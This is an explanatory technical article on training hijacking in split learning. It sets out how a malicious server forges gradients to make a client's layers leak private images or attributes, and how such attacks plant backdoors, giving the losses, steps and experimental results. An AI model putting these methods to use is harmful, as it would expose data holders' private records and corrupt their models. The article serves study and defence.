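# Split learning and training hijacking: how a malicious server takes over a client's training, and how the protocol could be secured

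## How split learning works and why the server controls what the client learns

Split learning is a way of training one neural network on two machines. A data holder, the client, runs the first layers of the network on its own computer, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. The client sends the server the outputs of its layers but not the raw data. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed the method for fields such as health care and finance, where the law or professional ethics often forbid sharing records.

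The server also sends back the signal from which the client's layers learn. A dishonest server can make up that signal to train the client's layers for its own purpose. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) named this training hijacking in *SplitGuard*. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) had already published the first example, the feature-space hijacking attack, in *Unleashing the Tiger*. This attack makes the client's outputs easy for the server to turn back into private data.

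### Why data holders use it

A hospital that wants to train a large network usually has too few examples and too little computing power. Gupta and Raskar addressed both problems. To measure how much pooling data helps, they divided standard image collections among ten data holders. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 72.53% accuracy when trained on one holder's tenth of the data and 92.45% when trained with all ten holders.

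The saving in computation is larger still. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) compared the method with federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and a server averages the results. With 100 clients training an image network called VGG on CIFAR-10, each split learning client used 0.1548 teraflops of computation against 29.4 for a federated client, about 190 times less. In a test with another network, ResNet, split learning used twice as much bandwidth as federated learning with 100 clients (6 gigabytes per client against 3), but half as much with 500 (1.2 against 2.4).

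Poirot, Vepakomma and colleagues soon tested split learning on medical images. In *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019), they trained networks on 9,000 retinal photographs and 156,535 chest X-rays, spread over as many as 50 participants, and found that performance held steady however many took part.

More recent work has turned to language models and small devices. According to *SplitLite* (2026), adapting a language model of three billion weights typically takes over 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, even with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. Many phones and sensors have less. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for small and medium-sized companies, which cannot afford to adapt a large model themselves and hesitate to upload their documents to a cloud provider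 that could.

### One round of training

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each weight. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

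Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works from the last layer to the first. Each layer receives the derivative of the loss with respect to its output and uses it to compute the derivatives with respect to its weights and its input. It then passes the input derivative to the layer before it. A layer needs nothing else from later layers, so the network can be cut in two and run on different machines.

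In the simplest form of split learning, one round goes as follows.

1. The client runs a batch of private examples x through its layers f and obtains the activations z = f(x), which the literature also calls "smashed data". The layer that produces them is the cut layer.
2. The client sends z and the labels to the server.
3. The server runs z through its own layers and computes the loss L.
4. The server backpropagates through its layers, updates their weights, and arrives at g = ∂L/∂z, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations.
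5. The server sends g, the returned gradient, to the client.
6. The client continues the backpropagation from g through its own layers and updates their weights.

Gupta and Raskar proved from the chain rule that this procedure yields the same network as training on a single machine, provided that the starting weights and the order of the data are the same. In their experiments, the split network reached 99.20% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the ordinary network reached 99.18%. Both reached 57.1% on the much larger ImageNet collection. The proof depends on g being the derivative of the agreed loss, but nothing in the six steps enforces this.

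### What the returned gradient decides

Write w for all the client's weights and η for the learning rate. The Jacobian J = ∂z/∂w is the table of derivatives of every activation with respect to every weight. In the vector form of backpropagation, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto set out, a layer multiplies the incoming gradient by a transposed Jacobian. For the client as a whole this gives

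∂L/∂w = Jᵀg, and hence the update w ← w − ηJᵀg.

J depends on the client's data and weights, which the server doesn't have. The server supplies g, and the loss function, the server's layers and the labels affect the client's weights only through g. If the server picks another function h of the activations and returns ∂h/∂z, the client takes a step of gradient descent on h, just as it would have on the agreed loss.

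The server can therefore steer the client without knowing J. It only has to decide what kind of activations it wants, and the client's own backpropagation determines how the weights change. Pasquini and colleagues accordingly assume an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the weights of the client's layers. In the version they describe, the clients choose the architecture and keep their part of it secret. In Gupta and Raskar's earlier version, the server designs the network and sends the first client a description of the layers to run. This difference matters for some attacks, but the client updates its weights by the same rule in both versions.

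Suppose a client has a single weight and computes f(x) = wx, with x = 2, w = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. The activation is 1, and the Jacobian with respect to w is x = 2. If the server's part passes the activation on unchanged, the label is 0.6 and the loss is half the squared error, an honest server returns the gradient g = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A dishonest server trying to make the activations larger returns −3 instead.

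| | Returned g | Gradient of w (2 × g) | New w | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Dishonest server | −3 | −6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The client runs the same code both times. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, the backward pass takes a gradient as an argument and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian, regardless of where the gradient came from. The value −3 doesn't look wrong either, because an honest server would have returned it for a label of 4. In this small example, a client that knew the label and the server's rule could recompute the gradient and detect that it was false. A real client may know the label, but it can't recompute the gradient because the gradient also depends on the server's layers, which the client has never seen and which change every round.

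### Labels, turns and parallel clients

The six steps describe label-sharing split learning. Labels can be as sensitive as the data, for instance when they record who has a disease, so Gupta and Raskar also proposed a label-private version, known as U-shaped split learning. In this version, the client holds the first and last layers, and the server holds the middle ones. The server sends the output of its layers to the client, which finishes the forward pass, computes the loss itself, and returns a gradient. The server backpropagates this gradient through the middle layers and sends g to the client's first layers as before. Liu and colleagues note that this doubles the traffic but consider it essential for language models. The labels there are the training text shifted by one position, so a client that shared them would reveal the text to the server.

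Even when the client keeps the labels, the server still sends the gradient that trains the client's first layers, so the client does not control what those layers learn. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the server can feed arbitrary values to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient they return, and send a forged gradient to the first layers.

In the original protocol, multiple clients take turns training. Before its turn, a client fetches the weights of the client that trained last, either directly or as an encrypted file from a server, and continues training from them. Any changes a forged gradient made to one client's layers therefore pass to the next client.

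Turn-taking is slow because all clients but one are idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets the clients work in parallel. Each client exchanges activations and gradients with the main server. At the end of each round, a second machine, the fed server, averages the clients' layers and sends the result to all of them. In the paper's measurements with several clients, this was four to six times faster than taking turns. Averaging does not protect the clients if the main server sends forged gradients to all of them. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work at least as well on SplitFed, because the server receives larger batches of activations.

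Newer systems give the server more influence. In *DynSL* (Radovič, Akkus and colleagues, 2026), the server decides how many layers each client trains and moves the cut during training as devices slow down or speed up. On 24 devices of different kinds, *DynSL* shortened training by up to about 30% compared with the best earlier adaptive method. When a client takes on more layers, it receives their weights from the server, so a dishonest server could influence those layers' starting weights as well as their updates.

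### The privacy claimed for the method

Gupta and Raskar sketched a security argument but said that a rigorous analysis was outside their scope. They conceded that a server that knew the client's current weights could build a decoder and turn the activations back into data, so security depends on whether the server can find those weights. If the client's part contains a fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) with N outputs, reordering those outputs leaves a network that works just as well, so there are at least N! equivalent arrangements (N! is the product of all whole numbers up to N). For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a server that tested one arrangement per second would need longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

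Thapa and colleagues cited this reasoning when they called it "highly unlikely" that a server could infer the raw data from a client with large enough fully connected layers. They allowed that small client networks carry more risk, and they added noise as a further measure. Similar claims continued after the first hijacking attack. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023), a comparison on five health datasets, claims that split learning has a lower risk of inversion than federated learning. Radovič and colleagues are more cautious, claiming only "some degree of privacy".

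The factorial correctly measures how hard a blind search for the client's weights would be if the server had no part in setting them. But in split learning the server helps set them at every round, and it can push the client towards activations for which it already has a decoder. Pasquini and colleagues describe the protection that remains as "security through obscurity". The description is harsh but fits the argument from N!, which relies entirely on the server not knowing something.

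### Semi-honest and malicious servers

How far the claims hold depends on how the server behaves. A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. In the threat model of *Gradient Mirage* (2026), for example, the server performs every computation as agreed, logs the activations and gradients that cross the cut, and analyses them afterwards. Such a server can mount passive inference attacks, which recover private data without altering anything the client receives.

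A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, make the same distinction between passive and active attacks, and observe that passive attacks are harder to detect while active ones give the attacker more control. Training hijacking is an active attack because the server has to send a false gradient. Clients also usually depend on the server for the validation error, which shows whether training has gone on long enough. Pasquini and colleagues note that a server can misreport this error to keep clients training until the attack has succeeded.

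Much of the early confidence in split learning rested on the assumption that the server is semi-honest. Thapa and colleagues explicitly assume that their servers observe and calculate but never modify what they send. They justify this by saying that hospitals admit only platforms they have reason to trust, and opt out if a platform turns out to be malicious. Many medical projects do begin this way, but it protects a hospital only if the hospital can find out that a platform is malicious. *SecureSplit* (2026) covers a different threat, in which malicious clients poison their own data or activations to corrupt the finished model.

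### Why the client cannot simply test its model

In federated learning, each client holds the whole network, so it can easily check whether the model serves the agreed purpose by running it on its own examples and counting the correct answers. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that training hijacking does not exist as an attack in federated learning. The check would immediately expose a model diverted entirely from its task, but it would miss a manipulated model that kept its accuracy. Federated learning can also leak data. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) points to attacks that reconstruct raw inputs from the gradients that clients share.

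A split learning client has only the model's first layers, which turn an image into a long list of numbers, called activations, rather than a prediction. To measure accuracy, it needs the server to cooperate by running the remaining layers. Erdoğan and colleagues explain how a dishonest server would respond. The server sends the client gradients that serve the attack, but also uses the client's activations to train a separate set of layers as the protocol prescribes. When the client asks for a test, the server uses these layers to answer. They can still be accurate despite the hijacking, because activations that let the server reconstruct an image generally also let it classify the image.

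The label-private version protects the client only slightly better. The client computes the loss itself, so it would probably notice if the server sent arbitrary values to the client's last layers and the loss did not fall. But the server can keep a separate set of honest layers, send their outputs to the client, and train them with the gradients the client returns.

A client could also train its own final layers and run the test without the server. But it would then be doing the work it adopted split learning to avoid, and good accuracy would still not rule out a hijack, for the reason just given. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that the server can cheat on any check it knowingly takes part in, so the client has to test the server during ordinary training, without the server noticing.

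## How the feature-space hijacking attack recovers private data

The feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) has two phases. In the set-up phase, the server returns false gradients that train the client's layers to produce activations the server can already decode. In the inference phase, it decodes the activations into approximate copies of the private examples. The client runs the ordinary protocol throughout. Training usually makes many passes over the same data, so a server that finishes the set-up early can decode the whole private dataset on the next pass. Pasquini and colleagues write that the server also learns which client owns each example, because the clients send their activations separately.

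### What the server needs to know

The server in this attack doesn't know the client's architecture, its weights, or the task the clients are training for. It does know the shape of the activations, because it receives them every round. It also has a shadow dataset, which contains examples of the same kind as the private data. If the clients train on faces, the server needs photographs of faces, but they can be of other people and don't need labels. Some earlier studies of leakage assumed a stronger attacker, with access to leaked pairs of private examples and their activations.

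The shadow dataset is the most demanding of these assumptions. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) make the same assumption for their own attack in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. They argue that client and server must agree on the type of data before training to choose a suitable network, so the server can collect public data of that type. This is convincing for faces and everyday photographs, but for records that only hospitals hold, the server would depend on whatever research collections exist.

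### Three networks and three losses

The server trains three networks of its own instead of its part of the agreed network. Below, s stands for shadow examples, x for private examples and f for the client's layers.

| Network | Input | Training goal |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder E | Shadow examples s | Turn each example into an array of the same shape as the client's activations |
| Decoder R | The encoder's outputs E(s) | Turn each array back into the example it came from |
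| Discriminator D | The encoder's outputs E(s) and the client's activations f(x) | Give the encoder's outputs a score near 1 and the client's activations a score near 0 |

The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. Their loss is the mean squared error between the original and the copy:

L(E, R) = ‖R(E(s)) − s‖².

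The discriminator's loss is

L(D) = log(1 − D(E(s))) + log D(f(x)),

which falls as D scores the encoder's outputs closer to 1 and the client's activations closer to 0. The third loss is the one the server imposes on the client:

L(f) = log(1 − D(f(x))).

It falls as the discriminator's score for the client's activations rises, that is, as D mistakes them for the encoder's outputs.

A round of the set-up phase then runs as follows.

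1. The client sends z = f(x), as the protocol prescribes.
2. The server draws a batch of shadow examples and updates E and R to reduce the first loss.
3. The server updates D to reduce the second loss.
4. The server holds D fixed, computes the third loss on z, and backpropagates through D to obtain g = ∂L(f)/∂z.
5. The client receives g, continues the backpropagation through its own layers, and updates their weights.

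For the client, step 5 is the same as in honest training, but the server has chosen log(1 − D(z)) as the function of the activations that the client's gradient descent will reduce. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as training a generative adversarial network (GAN) jointly with the client. In a GAN, one network learns to produce outputs that a second network cannot distinguish from genuine ones. Here the client's layers are the first network, and the client trains them itself.

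In this form, the third loss hardly trains the client early in the attack. D squeezes a raw score a into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, and the derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D. At first, D easily recognises the client's activations and scores them near 0, so the returned gradient is also close to zero. In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss, which works on unbounded scores. The server trains D to widen the gap between the average score of the encoder's outputs and that of the client's activations, and returns the gradient that raises the client's score. A gradient penalty keeps D from changing too steeply. They found that this made the attack much more stable and faster.

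Once the set-up is complete, the server computes R(f(x)) for every batch it receives.

### Why the decoder works on private data

The server trains its decoder to invert the encoder E, then uses it to invert the client's network f. If the client's activations have the same distribution as the encoder's outputs, meaning that any pattern of numbers is equally likely to come from either, then the decoder receives the kind of input it was trained on and should return a realistic image. Matching the distributions doesn't require the server to compare f(x) with E(x) for the same x, which it couldn't do without the private data.

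However, a reconstructed image can look realistic and still be wrong. Suppose the private data and the shadow data are both single numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the encoder and decoder leave every number unchanged. A client that computes f(x) = x and a client that computes f(x) = −x then produce outputs with the same distribution, so no discriminator can tell them apart. The decoder recovers the first client's data but gets every sign wrong for the second. More generally, if T is any rearrangement of the data that preserves their distribution, a client with f(x) = E(T(x)) reaches the best possible score, but the decoder returns T(x) instead of x.

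Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the loss the server imposes on the client is a proxy for what it would ideally minimise, the distance between f(x) and E(x). They don't prove that reducing the loss reduces the distance. Their evidence is the reconstruction error they measured in experiments, where they had the private images for comparison.

There are still reasons to expect the proxy to work on photographs. Few rearrangements turn a collection of faces into an equally plausible collection of faces. Mirroring every face is one, but the client's layers could not easily learn to do it. In these experiments, those layers are mostly convolutional, so each output depends on a small patch of the input. The top left of the activations therefore describes the top left of the image in both the client's network and the server's encoder. This argument depends on the architecture, and the attack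 has failed on clients with a different one.

### Hidden labels and parallel clients

None of the three losses contains a label, so the attack doesn't need the labels that label-private split learning withholds from the server. Pasquini and colleagues state that FSHA performs identically in that setting, since the server can ignore the client's last layers. They extend the argument to networks divided among more than two machines, where any machine that passes a gradient back towards the data can replace it with a forged one.

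SplitFed is equally exposed to the attack, because the main server still computes every gradient that clients receive. The server can use one discriminator for all clients, so every client's layers move towards the same target, and averaging the layers doesn't undo this. Pasquini and colleagues derive this from the structure of the protocol and give no separate measurements for SplitFed.

### Reconstruction at four cut depths

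Pasquini and colleagues ran their main experiments on four image collections, giving the client the training part of each and the server the validation part. This favours the attacker, since both parts come from the same source.

The client's network began with a convolutional layer, followed by one to four residual blocks, depending on where the network was cut. A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The server's encoder was simpler, with at most four convolutional layers, because a simple encoder gives the client a smoother target to learn. The researchers built it differently from the client's network because the attack assumes that the server doesn't know the client's architecture. The attack was significantly faster when the encoder was more similar to the client's network.

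| Collection | Content | Approximate set-up iterations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 1,000 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters in 1,623 classes | 2,000 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 3,000 |

The reconstructions were adequate after these numbers of iterations, where one iteration is one batch. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, later ran the same code with 64 images per batch. At that size, 1,000 iterations are about one pass through the 60,000 training images of MNIST, so the attack can succeed very early in a normal training run.

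A deeper client network slowed the set-up, but the final error was nearly the same at all four cuts. This matters because practitioners had often recommended deeper cuts, thinking that more layers make the activations harder to invert. Pasquini and colleagues ran their remaining reconstruction tests at the deepest cut, which is the hardest for the attacker.

The layer sizes help explain the result. At the deepest cut, the client turns a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, into 4,096 activations, so its part of the network has enough room to pass on the whole image. Honest training does little to preserve details that don't help the task, but a hijacking server trains the client's network to keep them.

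### How closely the shadow data must match

The attacker needs some knowledge of the data. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) prove this for a client with a single linear layer in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*. If the rows of X are the private examples and W is the layer's weights, the activations are XW. For any orthogonal matrix U (a rotation or reflection, so UUᵀ is the identity), a second client with data XU and weights UᵀW produces the same activations, since XUUᵀW = XW.

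The server also cannot tell the two clients apart during training, whether the gradients it sends are honest or forged. If it returns a gradient G, the first client, which holds X, changes its weights by −ηXᵀG, and the second, which holds XU, changes its weights by −ηUᵀXᵀG. The second client's weights therefore remain Uᵀ times the first's, and their activations remain equal in every round. The proof applies to plain gradient descent but not exactly to Adam, a popular variant that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

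If X holds photographs, however, XU usually looks like noise, so anyone who knows that the data are photographs can rule it out. The shadow dataset provides that knowledge. The proof therefore shows that FSHA needs prior information, but not how much. Evidence on how much it needs comes from experiments in which the shadow data differed from the private data.

In the mildest case, Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA with shadow images from UTKFace, another face dataset. UTKFace covers ages 0 to 116 and several ethnic groups, while CelebA consists of celebrities, most of them white and within a narrower age range. The reconstruction error was almost the same as with shadow images from CelebA itself. The reverse attack, on UTKFace with shadow images from CelebA, did about as well and even recovered pictures of infants and black-and-white photographs, which CelebA lacks.

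A harder test used everyday photographs. The private images came from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The shadow images came from STL-10, which has ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, so about 95% of the private classes were missing from the shadow data. After 2,000 iterations, the reconstructions had altered colours and missing details but still resembled the private images.

The medical test used two collections of skin photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining lesions. The server had the 900 images of ISIC-2016, and the client had HAM10000, a more varied set of 10,015. The attack again produced recognisable reconstructions within 2,000 iterations. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such images could be used to re-identify patients, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a small public collection can be enough to reconstruct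 images from a larger private one.

They also ran the attack ten times, each time removing a different digit from the server's MNIST images and using 15,000 set-up iterations. The error on the missing digit was only slightly higher than on the others, except when that digit was 0. They suggest that the decoder interpolates between shapes it has learned, and that a zero is harder to compose from the other digits. The reconstructed zeros were still legible.

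Gawron and Stubbings of the data company LiveRamp found a clearer failure with Fashion-MNIST. When they removed tops from the shadow data, the reconstructed tops mostly kept their shapes, probably because the remaining classes included similar garments. When they removed bags, the class least like the others, some bags were reconstructed as shoes.

Matching distributions allows this kind of error, and it would be hard for an attacker to spot, because computing the reconstruction error requires the private images. The attacker can check whether a picture looks like an item of clothing, but a shoe passes that check even when the reconstruction is wrong. A few such mistakes matter little to an attacker who wants a rough idea of a client's data, but they could badly mislead one who wants to know what a particular patient's scan shows.

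### Inferring a single attribute

An attacker may want only one fact about each example, such as a patient's sex. Pasquini and colleagues adapted FSHA for this by replacing the decoder with a classifier that predicts the attribute from the encoder's outputs. The server trains the encoder and classifier together on shadow examples labelled with the attribute, using binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no question. The discriminator and the loss imposed on the client don't change.

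The classifier is a single linear layer, so the encoder has to place the two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The discriminator then pushes the client's activations into the same arrangement, and the server infers the attribute by checking which side of the boundary each activation falls on.

In tests that used CelebA and UTKFace in different combinations as private and shadow data, the server inferred whether a face was a man's or a woman's with over 90% accuracy. This took fewer iterations than a full reconstruction because the client's layers have to preserve only one distinction instead of every pixel. According to Pasquini and colleagues, this simpler goal is also harder for defences to block.

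The method also handles attributes with more than two values. On the AT&T collection, which has ten photographs each of 40 people, the server identified the person in every image after a small number of iterations. However, the classifier can only learn to recognise people who appear in its labelled shadow data, so a server would already need photographs of the 40 people and their identities. It would then learn which of them are in the private data and which images are theirs.

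The main drawback of this variant is that the server needs labeled data. Ordinary FSHA can use any collection of faces, but a server that wants to infer a diagnosis needs examples labeled with diagnoses. With those labels, the server can make the client's activations encode almost any property it chooses, and later attacks use the same ability to plant backdoors.

### Independent re-runs

Several groups have repeated the attack. Gawron and Stubbings used the published code to reproduce the MNIST reconstructions in 10,000 iterations. They found that differential privacy, which adds noise to the client's updates, delayed the attack but did not stop it. *UnSplit* (2021) compares FSHA on MNIST with a passive attack that needs the client's architecture but no shadow data. The two performed about equally until FSHA had run for around 1,000 set-up iterations, which agrees with the original figure.

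Zhu and colleagues tested their own implementation of FSHA on a harder target. They criticise earlier studies for attacking shallow client networks with unusually wide layers, which produce more output channels than small images need. The extra activations carry more information about the input. Their own client held the first 15 layers of ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer network for small photographs, and trained on CIFAR-10. FSHA still worked, and its reconstructions looked slightly better than those of their own passive attack, although their introduction lists FSHA among the attacks that fail in such settings.

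The criticism of width is also weaker for the deepest cut in the original study. After 15 layers, ResNet-20 turns a 32 × 32 image into 4,096 activations, the same number that the client network of Pasquini and colleagues produced for an image of that size. The re-run was harder mainly because its client had more layers and its images were more varied.

In other respects it was easier, because the server's shadow data were a random half of the same collection and its encoder had the same architecture as the client's layers, an architecture that the original attacker doesn't know. Pasquini and colleagues trained the hijacked client at a learning rate of 0.00001, and Zhu and colleagues kept that value, although they used 0.001 for honest training. In the protocol as Pasquini and colleagues describe it, the clients choose such settings. A server could slow down a client that uses plain gradient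 descent by sending smaller gradients, but Adam largely cancels the change of scale, and both studies used Adam. These experiments therefore don't show how well FSHA works on a client with a learning rate a hundred times higher.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) reports another test of FSHA, on CIFAR-10. The client ran the first layers of MobileNet, a network designed for phones. The researchers gave the server 5,000 shadow images from CINIC-10, a related collection, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR-10. FSHA recovered fine detail but shifted the colours of some images, much as it had in the original TinyImageNet test.

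Both later studies also confirm a weakness of FSHA. The attack abandons the agreed task and trains the client's layers to imitate the server's encoder instead. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss on the agreed task fell much more slowly under FSHA than under their passive attack, which leaves training intact. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* says that FSHA makes the client's layers useless for their original purpose. Several defences try to detect the attack by looking for this change of goal.

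### Fully connected client layers

FSHA failed most clearly when Semenov and colleagues replaced the client's convolutional layers with one or more fully connected ones. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack reconstructed a convolutional client's images well but failed completely against the fully connected client. To rule out a poor match between the client's and server's architectures as the cause, the researchers also varied the server's networks from residual to fully connected, and the result did not change.

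Their measurements show that the attack broke down in the client's training against the discriminator. The encoder and decoder reproduced the shadow images equally well in both cases. But the client's activations collapsed into a few clusters instead of spreading over the whole range of the encoder's outputs, so the decoder turned images of every class into pictures of only a few classes. This problem, known as mode collapse, is common in GANs.

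A fully connected layer can mix any pixel with any other, so position in the activations no longer has to correspond to position in the image. That removes one of the constraints that help a convolutional client reach the right match. Semenov and colleagues offer the related explanation that the weights of a fully connected layer can absorb a rotation like U in their proof, whereas a convolutional layer's structure is too rigid to do so.

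Neither explanation proves that such clients are safe. The theorem assumes a server with no prior knowledge, while the FSHA server has a shadow dataset. The experiments tested one attack on two simple datasets, and better training methods can sometimes fix mode collapse. Still, the result disproves the claim that a malicious server can steer any client to any target. The server chooses the loss that the client's gradient descent reduces, but it can't guarantee that the descent reaches a solution useful for the attack.

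### Small images and deployed systems

All the reconstructions described above are of small images. Pasquini and colleagues resized digits, clothes and characters to 32 × 32 pixels, and faces, skin lesions and everyday photographs to 64 × 64. Medical scans usually have far more pixels, and a diagnosis may depend on details that disappear at 64 × 64. With larger images, the decoder would have more to reconstruct and the discriminator would have more to compare. These experiments don't show how the number of iterations or the error would grow with image size.

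Pasquini and colleagues also tested FSHA only on images, as did the groups that repeated the attack. They describe it as independent of the domain, and its three losses do apply to any data that a network can encode and decode. But networks for text and tabular data often begin with fully connected layers, as Semenov and colleagues point out, so success on convolutional image networks is a poor guide to how FSHA would perform there. Text poses another difficulty because the decoder has to recover discrete words, and a small error can change a word entirely.

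None of these studies reports an attack on a deployed system. The attacks that Khan and Michalas describe in their 2025 review are also research demonstrations. Potential targets exist, however. Pasquini and colleagues mention commercial and open-source software that implements split learning, and start-ups that use it to train models on real data. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack, because a client runs the same code whether or not it is hijacked and would have to look for the attack to find it.

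## Hijacking used to plant backdoors

A server that controls what the client's layers learn can corrupt the finished model as well as read private data, for example by planting a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choice when the input contains a trigger. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that normally recognises cats but labels them "dog" when the attacker has added a small white square to the picture.

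FSHA breaks confidentiality (keeping information secret) by reconstructing the client's images. A backdoor instead breaks integrity (keeping a system free of tampering) and may reveal nothing about the training data.

Shabbir and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a sum of two losses. If F is the whole network, x′ is the input x with the trigger added, y is the correct label and t is the label the attacker wants, the attacker minimises the average of

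L(F(x), y) + λ L(F(x′), t),

where λ sets the weight of the backdoor. Experiments accordingly report two numbers: accuracy on normal inputs, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model labels t. Neither means much alone. A ten-class model that always answers t has a success rate of 100%, but its accuracy of about 10% would give it away.

### Why the server needs the client's layers

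An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding examples to the training data that contain the trigger and have the label t. Khan and Michalas point out that a malicious client can do this easily, but a malicious server has no access to the data.

The server owns the later layers and can train them as it likes, but they receive only activations, and the trigger is in the raw input. If the client's layers f discard the trigger, then f(x′) = f(x), and no later layers can distinguish the triggered input x′ from the clean input x. Even if some trace of the trigger survives, the server must know what that trace looks like before it can train its layers to respond to it.

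A server that takes part in every prediction could falsify the answers without a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful when the server hands over its layers after training, or when the attacker wants to control the model from outside by presenting an input that contains the trigger. *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) mentions impersonation in face recognition as an example.

### Copying a model that recognises the trigger

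*How to backdoor split learning* (2023) keeps the alignment step of FSHA but replaces the encoder with a shadow model that stands in for the client's layers. The server trains this model on labelled shadow data, some of which contains the trigger.

*SplitOut* describes the method as training two classifiers on the shadow model's outputs. One learns the agreed task, and the other, the auxiliary model, learns to detect whether an image carries the trigger. The auxiliary model forces the shadow model to separate triggered images from clean ones. Once the client's layers imitate the shadow model, they should separate them too. The method closely resembles the version of FSHA that infers a single attribute, with the trigger as the attribute.

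An honest client never trains on a triggered image, so the server can only match the client's activations on clean images to the shadow model's. As with reconstruction, matching the distributions doesn't guarantee the result, which here is that the client's layers also copy the shadow model's response to the trigger, so the evidence for the attack is experimental. *How to backdoor split learning* reports high attack accuracy without harm to the main task. In *IBAS*, Xi, Peng and Tang (2025) add that the success rate and the normal accuracy depend on how much public data the server has, because the client learns the agreed task through the shadow model.

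### Starting from an honestly trained model

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) designed the attack in *Chronic Poisoning* to reduce that dependence and to avoid the sharp early drop in accuracy that alignment alone causes, which may alert the client. The attack therefore begins with honest training, and it has three stages.

1. **Steal.** Client and server train on the agreed task. After each client's turn, the server freezes its own layers and trains a shadow model to work with them, using shadow data that include triggered examples.
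2. **Finetune.** The server trains the shadow model, the auxiliary model and its own layers together on the shadow data, without the client.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes the shadow model and its own layers. It then returns gradients that serve two goals: making the client's activations resemble the shadow model's, and keeping the client accurate on the agreed task.

Yu and colleagues call this server semi-honest because it appears to follow the protocol, but its false gradients make it malicious.

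The experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with ten clients and a white square as the trigger. The server had between 500 and 2,500 shadow images. In the results below, the client held the layers up to and including the first residual block. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Collection | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
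| MNIST | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

Planting the backdoor raised the error rate on the main MNIST task from 0.9% to 5.7%, more than sixfold, so Yu and colleagues understate the effect when they call it limited. Anyone who knows how well networks normally do on MNIST would notice, but a hospital training on a new kind of scan has no such benchmark. The backdoor's success rate also varied with the true and target classes, and was only 52% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on MNIST for the hardest pairs.

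### The study that found split learning resistant

In the first experiments on the question, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) had instead concluded that split learning is highly resistant to backdoors planted by the server (*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*). The attacks did poorly even though the attacker had the labels, the client's architecture and a dataset as large as each client's, and used a large trigger of 8 × 8 pixels on images no larger than 32 × 32.

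They tried two attacks. In the surrogate client attack, the server runs its own copy of the client's layers on data of which half carry the trigger, and trains on a weighted average of the two losses:

L = α L(client) + (1 − α) L(surrogate).

In the autoencoder attack, the server trains one clean and one backdoored copy of the whole network. It then trains an autoencoder to turn clean activations into backdoored ones, and passes half of the activations it receives from the client through the autoencoder before feeding them to its own layers.

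The surrogate client attack reached 100% success on MNIST but mostly failed on other datasets. Its better results, such as 78.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.7% on CIFAR-10, came mainly when the client held very few layers, and often when there was only one client. The autoencoder attack's success rate was near zero in most cases, and even on MNIST it reached at most 30% with a 4 × 4 trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures by comparing weight updates. To give an honest client exactly the update that a poisoned client would make, the server would have to rescale the gradient by a ratio that depends on the client's inputs, which the server cannot see. The algebra is sound, but an exact match is stricter than the attack requires. The client only has to end up with layers that carry the trigger, and alignment can work towards that over many rounds.

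The surrogate client attack also has a more basic limitation. The surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the client's activations z, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = α ∂L(client)/∂z.

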